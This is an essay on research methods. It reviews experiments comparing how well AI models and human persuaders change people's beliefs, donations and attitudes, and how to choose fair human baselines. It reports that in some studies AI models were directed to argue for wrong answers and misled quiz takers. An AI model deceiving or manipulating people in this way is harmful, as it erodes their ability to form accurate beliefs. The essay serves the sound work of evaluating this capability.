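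### Distrust, and a follow-up with a borrowed baseline

Claude's lead also depended on the length of the quiz. Its compliance rate started about 13 points above the humans' rate and then fell by about one point per question, while the human rate stayed level. By the tenth question the lead had shrunk to around 4 points. With the same AI and the same humans, a one-question quiz would have shown a much larger gap than a ten-question quiz.

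The decline came mainly from deceptive questions, on which compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 points each time. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. Sometimes a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, which suggests that they had noticed the deception. After such an experience, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. After the same experience with human persuaders, compliance with them barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

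Liu and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis. The better explanation for the decline is that something about Claude's manner made its failures do more harm to its later attempts. Quiz takers who spot a wrong answer probably also know more than others, which would make them harder to mislead later, but that would have hurt the human persuaders too. The lead on the first question is probably the better guide for a single lie on an important subject, while the decline matters more for an assistant that people consult every day.

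In a follow-up, the researchers used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Of the 559 new participants, 374 talked with DeepSeek and 185 worked alone. The researchers did not have time to run a new arm with human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions that appeared in both quizzes.

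| Compliance on shared questions | DeepSeek | Human persuaders (first experiment) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.6% | 59.3% | No |
| Truthful | 91.9% | 89.8% | No |
| Deceptive | 34.7% | 28.2% | Yes |

Because the human arm came from a different experiment, quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person. Participants in the second experiment were about three years older on average, and they discussed conspiracy theories between the trivia questions, which could have put them on their guard. Differences like these could raise or lower the gap. One remedy is to subtract each experiment's control group results on the shared questions, although this doesn't help if one set of people was more persuadable.

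The comparison with DeepSeek's own control group doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to those two groups at random. Across all the questions in the follow-up, DeepSeek raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when truthful and lowered it to 57.8% when deceptive. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek can persuade people, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with human persuaders.

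### Paying people to report what they believe

A two-option answer shows a change in confidence only when that confidence crosses 50%. If a quiz taker's confidence in the Beagle drops from 95% to 60%, they still choose the Beagle, and the persuader appears to have had no effect. Confidence ratings can capture the drop, but the quiz bonuses depended only on the answers, so participants had no financial reason to rate their confidence carefully.

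Economists have a way to pay for such ratings, called the binarized scoring rule. The participant reports a probability $r$ that a statement is true and can win a fixed prize. If the statement turns out to be true, the chance of winning is $1-(1-r)^2$, and if it is false, the chance is $1-r^2$. A participant whose real belief is $p$ then has an overall chance of

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

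The report $r$ appears only in the last term, which is smallest when $r=p$, so participants have the best chance of winning the prize if they report honestly. Their attitude to risk should not matter, because the report changes only their chance of winning a single prize, not its size, and everyone who wants the prize should prefer a higher chance of getting it.

Take a quiz taker who is 70% sure that a statement is true:

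| Report | Chance of winning if true | Chance of winning if false | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 70% (honest) | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Reporting honestly gives quiz takers the best chance of winning the prize, but only by a small margin. A quiz taker who is 70% confident but reports 60% lowers their chance by one percentage point, which is worth 10p if the prize is £10.

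*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the rule with probabilities that participants already knew, which made false reports recognisable. Explaining the payment rule in detail, including how each report affected the chance of winning, made participants misreport more often, and the false reports leaned towards 50%. As the table shows, a report of 50% gives the same chance of winning whatever happens. Some people may have misreported because they found that more comfortable than a better overall chance that is either 91% or 51%, depending on the outcome.

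In a persuasion experiment, this bias would make strong persuaders look weaker. Suppose average belief in a statement is 50% in the control group, 60% after a human persuader and 80% after an AI. If everyone reports a number halfway between their belief and 50%, the reported averages are 50%, 55% and 65%. The measured gap between the AI and the human is then 10 points, although the true gap is 20.

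This result is in tension with Smith's condition that participants should understand how their reward depends on what they do. A sensible compromise is to tell participants that honest reporting gives them the best chance of the prize and to show the formula only to those who ask. Every arm should get the same wording, or a difference in reporting could be mistaken for a difference in persuasion. The rule also works only for statements that someone can eventually check, so it can't be used to reward honest opinions on questions such as whether libraries should open on Sundays.

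### Giving persuadees assigned preferences

Researchers can get around this last limit by telling persuadees what to want, much as Smith told his buyers what an otherwise worthless commodity was worth to them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used this method in a persuasion game. (Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they know and want.)

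In one version of the game, a persuadee chooses among three proposals for AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things: the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The researchers tell the persuadee which of these to like, dislike or be indifferent to, and pay the persuadee $1 for choosing the proposal that best suits those values. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, and the persuadee starts with five.

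The researchers arranged the facts so that a persuader cannot win just by sharing all of them. Proposal C looks best given the five facts the persuadee starts with, but B is best given all nine. The persuader wants A, which looks best only if the persuadee learns two particular facts and does not learn two others. In some games the persuader could see the persuadee's values and knowledge, and in others the persuader had to work them out by asking.

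The researchers first tested persuasion on a computer program that considered only the facts and its assigned values, then on people who were assigned the same kind of values. The AI persuader was OpenAI's o3 model.

| Persuadee | Values and knowledge | o3 success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible to persuader | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People | Visible to persuader | 66% | 35% |
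| People | Hidden | 51% | 34% |

o3 failed against the program whenever it had to find out its target's values, but it succeeded in about half of such games against people. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the target's values were visible.

To find out why people were easier to persuade, Moore and colleagues checked whether the facts in each conversation would have convinced the program. In the games with hidden values, the facts would have convinced it only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was a human or o3. People must have been responding to something else, such as rhetoric, or being obliging. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person could choose the one the persuader wanted with no apparent loss.

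Assigned payoffs also let researchers check whether giving in was a mistake. In 19% of the games, the person's choice was worth more to them, given all the facts, than the program's would have been, and it was never worth less. The payoffs sometimes allowed both sides to gain. Researchers cannot use an attitude rating to distinguish in this way between persuasion that helps someone and persuasion that harms them.

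One of the experiment's two serious weaknesses is the number of games it excluded. Of 413 games, 47 were incomplete, and the researchers dropped another 182 because the persuadee's choice before the conversation did not fit the assigned values. That left 184 games, with only 35 in the smallest group. Because the persuadees made these choices before the conversation, the persuaders could not have influenced which games stayed in the analysis. But in about half of the completed games, the payoff had not given the persuadee the intended preference, either because they misunderstood the assigned values or because they did not care enough to follow them.

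The other weakness is that the experiment had no control arm. The researchers instead calculated how often a persuader would win against the program by stating facts at random. With $n$ facts, repeats included, the chance is

$$\frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

The denominator counts all possible sequences of facts, and $7^n$ of them avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting $6^n$ for each of the two necessary facts removes the sequences that leave it out. The $5^n$ sequences with neither necessary fact are subtracted twice, so the formula adds them back once. The result peaks at 7.5% when $n$ is six. This is a reasonable benchmark for the program, but people can change their minds for no good reason, and someone who picks blindly among three proposals will choose the persuader's a third of the time. Human persuaders succeeded 34% and 35% of the time, which is far above 7.5% but barely above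 33%. A group of persuadees who had a neutral chat and then chose again would have shown which benchmark is fairer.

In a final experiment, persuadees acted on their own values, which the researchers inferred from a survey. When those values were visible, o3 won 94% of its games and human persuaders won 54%. Exclusions were even heavier in this experiment, at 224 of 370 completed games, and the 94% figure is based on only 18 games.

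### Attitudes and the wish to please

Most political arguments concern questions with no correct answer and no assigned payoffs, so researchers usually ask people their opinion. In their attitude experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings of each policy. An average shift of a few points is hard to picture, so they also counted conversions. Among persuadees who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

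Attitude scales have ceilings too. The AI led human persuaders by 8.7 points among persuadees with fairly low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) but by only 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement (the 75th percentile), perhaps partly because people who already agreed could not move much further up the scale. Researchers who pick popular policies will therefore tend to find a smaller gap than those who pick unpopular ones.

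A more general worry is that persuadees lose nothing by giving an inaccurate rating. A persuadee who has spent 15 minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess what the study is about and may raise their rating to be helpful. Psychologists and economists call this an experimenter demand effect.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed measuring demand effects by deliberately inducing them. Researchers tell one randomly chosen group that they expect higher responses than usual and tell another that they expect lower ones. If the real demand effect is no stronger than these hints, the answer without any demand effect lies between the two groups' averages. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds were fairly narrow, averaging 0.13 standard deviations. Responses changed much more when researchers bluntly asked participants to do them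 a favour.

If attitude ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points. An effect of that size could not explain the roughly 13 points by which the AI moved persuadees in the first attitude experiment, but it could explain a good part of the 4.7 points achieved by ordinary online workers. Demand effects may also be stronger in persuasion experiments than in those 11 tasks, because the persuader openly argues for one side.

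The AI–human gap is less vulnerable to demand effects. If persuadees are equally keen to please in both arms, the demand effect raises both averages by the same amount and cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. It does not cancel out if one kind of persuader makes the expected answer more obvious. Researchers can test this by adding the deliberate hints to both arms and checking whether persuadees respond to them equally. They should also check their own instructions for wording that could create demand effects. Moore and colleagues, for instance, told persuadees they should listen to the other player to help them choose, which may have raised success rates for both o3 and human persuaders.

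### Donating real money

People are less likely to do a researcher a favour when it costs them money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The persuadees talked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity, or, in the control arm, with an AI about a non-political topic.

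| Arm | Persuadees | Effect on donation (points of the £1 bonus) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | +21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | +6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |

One point is worth a penny, so the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The gap was 14.7 points, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is correct for the central estimates. But the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points, so the ratio is much less certain than the gap.

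Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 points. The second figure is harder to interpret because the donors in the two arms are different people. If the AI persuades reluctant people to give a few pence, for example, its average gift falls.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn against using attitude change to stand in for behaviour, or the reverse, even though the same kind of AI had also beaten canvassers from this firm on attitudes. They cite another of their papers from 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations packed with information, which do well at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

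In the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI to share concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, a strategy that had worked for political actions. In the attitude experiments, they had told it to provide a lot of information about the policy. The donation result shows that an AI can beat professionals at raising small sums when it uses a strategy suited to the task, but not that an AI that excels at changing opinions will automatically excel at changing behaviour.

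Persuaders also seem to succeed for different reasons on different outcomes. In the quiz, words of extreme certainty such as "absolutely" and "completely" statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead. In the attitude experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won. The two projects used different AI models, which may explain part of the difference, but it would be unwise to assume that a model's score on one type of task carries over to another.

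A donation also has limits as a measure of costly action. The money was a bonus the persuadees had just received, and they could lose at most £1 of it. People may part with an unexpected pound far more easily than with £50 of their wages. A gift to a well-known children's charity is also weak evidence of whether someone would act against their own interests, which was the concern behind OpenAI's old Critical level.

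### What remained months later

An effect that lasts an hour matters for a donation page but not for an election next year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their persuadees again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. The effects for these people were:

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
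|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI–human gap | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) |

The AI's effect fell to 1.9 points, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, though its confidence interval includes effects almost as large as the AI's. The gap between the two was still statistically significant but had shrunk by nearly three quarters.

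About four and a half months after their conversation, persuadees from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give. This time neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The estimated gap between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which rules out a lead close to the original 14.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still present after months is hard to attribute to persuadees telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it does not apply to the other 11, which could have been real persuasion that wore off, politeness that ended with the session, or both. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and not everyone returned, though return rates were similar for the AI and human arms in the attitude experiments.

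The timing of the measurement affects the verdict as much as the choice of outcome does. Suppose a regulator required stronger safeguards for any AI system that beats human persuaders by at least 3 points. The AI would meet that threshold if tested on the day of the conversation, but not if tested several months later. A threshold aimed at fraud, in which the victim pays within the hour, should use the immediate effect. A threshold aimed at lasting changes in public opinion needs a later measurement, or an experiment with repeated conversations, whose combined effect could be larger than that of a single conversation.

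### Winning over judges

The cheapest way to compare persuaders is to have an audience judge them, as OpenAI did when it had people grade replies from Reddit. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a more demanding contest, the Oxford-style debate, in which two sides formally argue for and against a motion. They entered Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against experienced human debaters, 20 in all. Each debate had six turns. Five independent raters then read an anonymised version, named a winner and scored the debaters on 11 aspects of quality.

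The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 in average score. Raters generally scored it above the humans for presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most matters of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing the case was. Five raters judged each of the 100 debates, giving 500 verdicts and a margin of error of at least 4 points either way. The win rate is therefore consistent with an even match.

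The 51.2% figure is a win rate, which doesn't measure persuasive effect. Every debate has a winner, even if no rater's opinion moves. Suppose 100 people who oppose Sunday opening for libraries listen to a debate about it. Sixty of them think the speaker in favour argued better, but all 100 still oppose the idea. The speaker has a win rate of 60% and a persuasive effect of zero. A clumsy speaker can also lose the debate but change everybody's mind by mentioning one fact.

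Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own views tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that side was the model or a human. A good argument may have caused both the vote and the shift, or raters may have adjusted their views to fit the verdict they had just given. There was also no control group that read something neutral, so it is unclear how much the raters' views would have shifted anyway.

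Persuadees' opinions of their partner have similar problems. After the donation conversations, persuadees rated the AI above the professional canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, since the AI is unlikely to have used every technique more than the canvassers did. In the attitude experiments, persuadees rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and a fact-checking system separately checked the claims. The correlation between the ratings and the actual share of inaccurate claims was only 0.05, so the ratings were of very little use for judging which persuader was more truthful.

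## Choosing the persuaders

After settling on an outcome, researchers need people for the human arm. Online workers on a flat fee are the easiest to recruit, and people with a proven record of changing minds are the hardest. The choice can greatly affect the result. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, but beat elite debaters who had received coaching by only about 3.

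### Ordinary people with nothing at stake

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with people who gained nothing by winning. They recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and paid each of them a flat €2.50 for a single debate. Participants did not have to show any skill at persuasion to take part, and they had no chance to improve because each debated only once.

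Each participant received a random motion, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a random side to defend. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and could use these details to tailor arguments. Each side had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the motion from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

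Salvi and colleagues then estimated the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's side. They compared each type of opponent with a person who had no information about the participant:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
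| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

If half of the people who debated a person ended up agreeing with their opponent, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 64%. Only GPT-4 with personal information had a statistically significant lead. Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without that information as on par with humans, but the confidence interval includes both a modest human lead and a large AI lead, so the experiment was too small to show that the two were equal.

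The 2025 paper also claimed that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The estimated benefit of personal information is still large, at 48.7%, but its interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so chance could explain it.

The human baseline in this study was weak for reasons beyond the flat fee. Each participant was both persuader and persuadee, and people defending one side have a reason to resist the other. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants' opinions tended to harden towards the side they had argued for. The study had no neutral control arm, so it is unclear how much of this hardening came from the opponent and how much from participants making their own arguments. Participants given a profile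 of their opponent also had no extra time to read it.

Because sides were assigned at random, some people argued for positions they did not hold. Salvi and colleagues checked whether this affected the result by keeping only the debates in which the opponent's side matched the opponent's own opinion. GPT-4 with personal information still did better, but the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%, so this is only mildly reassuring. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, while the human opponents wrote more.

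These people are close to the "typical, randomly assigned person" in OpenAI's old Medium level. The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 with a short profile could out-argue such a person when that person had no particular reason to try. It provides little evidence about skilled persuaders. Salvi and colleagues suggested adding competitive debaters and political campaigners to future comparisons.

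### Seven studies that disagree

Other early comparisons gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz by Liu and colleagues. It converted 12 results to a common scale, Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which would be half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

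The average was near zero, but the studies' results contradicted each other. Hölbling and colleagues attributed about 76% of the variation in the results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. They considered three possible causes: the language model used, whether it wrote a single message or held a conversation, and the subject, such as politics or health. None of these explained the disagreement by itself, but a statistical model that combined all three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that model, conversations favoured AI more than single messages did.

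That 82% is much less impressive than it looks. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined model may overfit, meaning that it may describe these results well without revealing anything general. The model uses six coefficients to describe seven studies, no two of which share the same combination of model family, format and subject, so it would fit almost any set of results. Its point of reference is a conversation with GPT-4 about health, which none of the studies included. It also ranks the GPT-3 family above GPT-4 when the other factors are equal, which is hard to believe.

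The analysis did not test whether the result depended on who the human persuaders were. A worker on a flat fee in the GPT-4 debates and a quiz persuader competing for a bonus both count as "human". Such differences may explain some of the disagreement between studies, but seven studies are too few to find out. A better test is to keep the task the same and vary the human persuaders.

### Five human groups on the same task

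Hackenburg and colleagues used five groups of human persuaders in their three attitude experiments. The policies discussed included abolishing the two-child benefit cap, keeping the monarchy and banning social media for under-16s. The AI persuaders were several recent language models, and the people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person.

| Human persuaders | How they qualified | Effect against control | AI's lead |
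|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Signed up on Prolific | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | Worked for a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | About 6 |
| Selected laypeople | Did well in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | About 6 |
| Elite debaters | Competed at world championship level | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | Debated at that level and used a coaching tool | 9.7 | About 3 |

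The AI's effect was about 13 points. Using coached debaters instead of random laypeople therefore cut its lead by more than half, but the AI was still more persuasive than every group.

The expert groups differed from the random laypeople in more than skill. They had larger prizes to compete for, and they could prepare. The table is good evidence of what each group achieved under its conditions, but it can't show how much of the 3.6-point difference between random laypeople and uncoached debaters came from debating ability.

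### A tournament to find talented amateurs

Persuasive people don't necessarily have jobs that involve persuasion. One way to find them is to let a large number of ordinary people try the task and keep the best. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tournament for this purpose, which worked in four steps:

1. They recruited 1,154 entrants through Prolific, without requiring any experience of persuasion.
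2. The entrants tried to persuade real persuadees over four rounds, and the researchers decided after each round who advanced. Entrants learned whether they had advanced but not how persuasive they had been.
3. By the end, the tournament had produced 9,475 conversations with 2,634 persuadees. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth of entrants to the first attitude experiment.
4. There, 87 of them held new conversations, and these gave the figure of 7.2 points.

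The researchers needed the last step because the scores they already had for the winners would have been too high. An entrant's score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, because some persuadees are easy to move and others would not change their minds for anyone. The top scorers tend to be both skilled and lucky, and only their skill carries over to the next conversation.

To see how large this distortion can be, let $\theta$ be an entrant's true persuasive effect and $\mu$ the average across all entrants. True effects vary between entrants with standard deviation $\tau$, and the outcome of a single conversation varies around the entrant's true effect with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true effect of someone who averages $s$ over $n$ conversations is

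$$E[\theta \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}\,(s - \mu)$$

The fraction is less than 1 whenever luck is involved, so the estimate lies between the entrant's score and the average. The fraction approaches 1 as the number of conversations grows.

Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and single conversations have one of 20, both invented figures. If the researchers pick the top tenth after everyone has held the same number of conversations, the winners look like this:

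| Conversations per entrant | Winners' apparent lead over the average | Winners' true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 32 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Entrants in the actual tournament averaged 8.2 conversations each, close to the eight in this example. With so few, nearly all of the winners' apparent lead in the example is luck, and many of the most persuasive entrants don't make the top tenth. Running the tournament in rounds helps, because the researchers can drop people who have done badly and learn more about those who remain. It doesn't remove the distortion, since anyone who survives a round probably had some luck in it.

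Here the distortion would make the AI look worse. Suppose the average entrant has an effect of 5 points. After eight conversations each, the top tenth would have an average score of 17.9, although their true effect is about 6. An AI with an effect of 13 points would seem nearly 5 points less persuasive than this group, when it is actually about 7 points more persuasive. A fresh test corrects this because the researchers pick the people before seeing the new conversations, so good and bad luck are equally likely. Any study that selects persuaders by their scores should use the results of a fresh test as its human baseline, not the scores used to select them.

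In the retest, the selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random ones. Some of that gap is presumably talent, but the selected laypeople had also practised through four rounds, were playing for larger prizes, and were probably keener, having stayed to the end. To isolate talent, a researcher could invite a random sample of the eliminated entrants to the same retest, with the same prizes, and compare the two groups.

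### Canvassers and debaters

For their third attitude experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Earlier field experiments had found canvassers effective at changing political attitudes through long conversations. The 19 had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and they received the policy topics a week in advance. They shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, about as much as the tournament winners did.

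This is a surprisingly small gain from 10,000 conversations. The most likely explanation is that much of a canvasser's skill does not transfer to a text chat about pensions policy. Canvassers can normally use their voice and appearance, and they usually ask for donations rather than try to change opinions. But the AI raised more money than they did even for a charity their firm had worked for, so an unfamiliar subject can't be the whole explanation.

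The debaters' experience was closer to the task, since competitive debating rewards people for quickly building a case on a subject they may not care about. Before the first experiment, each spent about an hour and a half in total on about five practice conversations with real persuadees, to get used to the chat software and the kind of people who sign up on Prolific. They achieved 8.3 points, the best result of any group without coaching.

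With only a few experts, each has to hold many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for around 1,000 conversations per human group, or more than 50 for each of 19 canvassers. The researchers found no decline in persuaders' effectiveness as they held more conversations, which suggests that fatigue had not lowered the experts' average.

The AI was instructed to provide a lot of information, which had been the most effective strategy for changing attitudes in earlier experiments. Its instructions therefore drew on evidence of what works on similar persuadees, while the debaters had practised without learning whether they had persuaded anyone. This gave the AI an advantage unrelated to how well a language model argues. The researchers' second experiment addressed this advantage directly.

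### Coaching the debaters

In that experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool. Debaters could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, review a record of their own performance, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in a conversation. For the first time, they could find out which of their conversations had worked.

The coached debaters had an effect of 9.7 points, the highest of any human group. But the direct estimate of the gain from coaching was 1.0 point and not statistically significant. The coaching tool may have helped slightly or not at all, and the AI stayed about 3 points ahead of the coached debaters.

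Coaching can teach debaters which arguments and facts to use, but they still have to type them. In the first experiment, debaters' messages averaged 51 words and took about a minute and a half to write. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead to how much information it can deliver in a conversation, and coached debaters tied with an AI restricted to human speed and message length. If that explanation is right, more coaching of the same kind would still be limited by how much debaters can type.

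Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training people does not appear to close the gap. That is fair for the one coaching tool they tested, but salespeople or barristers may spend years learning from their successes and failures. Debaters who return for a second experiment have also had more practice, so to measure the effect of the coaching itself, a researcher should coach a random half and let the others practise for the same amount of time without the tool.

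### What makes a persuader an expert

Researchers can call someone an expert because of credentials, experience or measured success. Credentials are the easiest to check. For example, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared GPT-4's messages with those of political communication experts, a group defined by profession, in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. This is normal practice in other fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline and what qualified them. For experts, developers must give their field and either their level of education or their relevant professional experience.

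A persuasion study should report at least as much, because readers otherwise can't tell what "expert" means. But qualifications are a better guide to skill in chemistry than in persuasion, because a chemist with a doctorate has passed examinations in the subject being tested, and there is no comparable examination in changing a stranger's mind. A career in political communication may depend more on judgement about strategy, or on pleasing clients, than on the effect of any one message.

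Experience has a similar weakness. People improve with practice when they can see what effect they had, but persuaders often can't. A canvasser knows whether someone signed the form but not whether that person would have signed it anyway. Debaters know only whether the judges picked them as the winner.

Choosing persuaders by their measured success on the same task avoids these problems. Someone who has moved persuadees further than others did, in a randomised experiment and again in a retest, is good at this task whatever their credentials. But this method requires many conversations (nearly 9,500 in the tournament), and its results depend on who enters. The most persuasive tenth of a pool of online workers may still be less persuasive than the average member of another profession. The elite debaters, chosen for their competition record, outperformed the tournament winners by 1.1 points.

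A researcher who wants the strongest possible baseline should therefore combine the approaches: recruit people with relevant credentials or experience, have them compete at the actual task, and retest the winners. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, has a baseline of roughly this kind. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score.

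Taking the best attempt makes sense in research, where a good solution is still good if its author found it by luck. In persuasion, it would bring back the distortion from the tournament. Suppose two equally skilled persuaders each hold eight conversations, with the same variation between conversations as in the example above. The higher of their two mean scores will be, on average, 4 points above their true effect. A persuasion researcher can use the scores to choose which persuader to keep, but then has to measure that person again.

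Recruiting experienced persuaders is enough to test whether an AI system could replace working canvassers, but the strength of a claim that it beats every human depends on how thoroughly researchers searched for strong opponents. Belluzzo and colleagues recruited experienced debaters because they had identified weak human baselines as a common fault in earlier research.

### People nobody has tested

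Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. Salespeople are perhaps the most serious omission. Many earn commission, so they have had a financial reason to improve, and those who can't sell tend to leave the job. But sales figures would be a poor way to choose among them, because they also depend on the product, the territory and the quality of the leads. A tournament among salespeople would be more informative, but expensive, since good ones can earn a lot elsewhere.

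Negotiators usually deal with people who have something to gain from an agreement, and they can make concessions. A persuader who can offer only arguments cannot use much of that skill. Politicians would lose the advantage of their fame in an anonymous chat.

The most important gap may be the absence of persuaders whom the persuadee already trusts. Every persuader in these experiments was a stranger, but much persuasion by text takes place between friends or between doctor and patient. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such relationships can make messages unusually effective, and that an AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience knows.

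Researchers could recruit pairs of friends, since they cannot randomly assign long friendships, and then randomly decide whether each persuadee talks with their friend, an AI or a human stranger. Comparing friends with strangers would show how much the friendship adds to persuasiveness, and comparing the AI with friends would show whether skill can make up for not having that relationship. This would be particularly useful for judging the threat of fraud, because a victim's family is often trying to talk them out of paying the fraudster.

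Until someone runs such experiments, the evidence applies only to strangers in text conversations. In that setting, the debaters are a demanding reference. An untested group would need an effect of about 13 points to match the AI, and no group has come close to that without coaching. Another profession is therefore less likely to reverse the result, though three kinds of expert are a small sample of the people who persuade others for a living.

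### When to rerun a baseline

A new AI model alone does not justify recruiting new human persuaders, since the people have not changed. But comparing the new model with the old human result, as Liu and colleagues did with DeepSeek, gives up random assignment. A cheaper compromise than a full rerun is to test the new model alongside a new control arm and a small arm of human persuaders recruited in the same way as before. If these persuaders have about the same effect as the earlier ones, researchers have some grounds for using the older, larger human sample, but they need a new one if the effect has clearly changed.

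Each of Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments included an AI arm and a control arm, which linked the experiments in this way. They found no meaningful differences in results between the experiments, which makes it more reasonable to compare canvassers from the third experiment with debaters from the first.

A change to the task calls for a new human baseline. Moving from text to voice could help canvassers more than it helps the AI, and longer conversations or a request for money could favour different persuaders. A new language, country or topic also calls for a new baseline. Even the same topic can need one if public opinion moves closer to the ceiling of the scale.

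People's reactions to AI can change as well. In the GPT-4 debates, participants correctly identified GPT-4 about three times out of four, and those who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's view. Salvi and colleagues caution that this belief may not have caused the movement, because people might have taken a well-written argument as a sign of AI. But if beliefs about AI affect persuasion, a result from early 2024 may not hold for persuadees who have since spent years talking to chatbots.

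The human baseline may also change over time. Persuaders can copy tactics they have seen AI systems use, or use the systems themselves. Salvi and colleagues forbade AI tools but still had to exclude 20 debates in which a participant showed clear signs of using a language model or of plagiarism. As these tools become part of ordinary work, a canvasser working without them may no longer represent the people a campaign would employ if it didn't use an AI persuader. Evaluators would then need two human groups, one working without AI to measure human ability and one using its normal tools to measure what the AI would replace.

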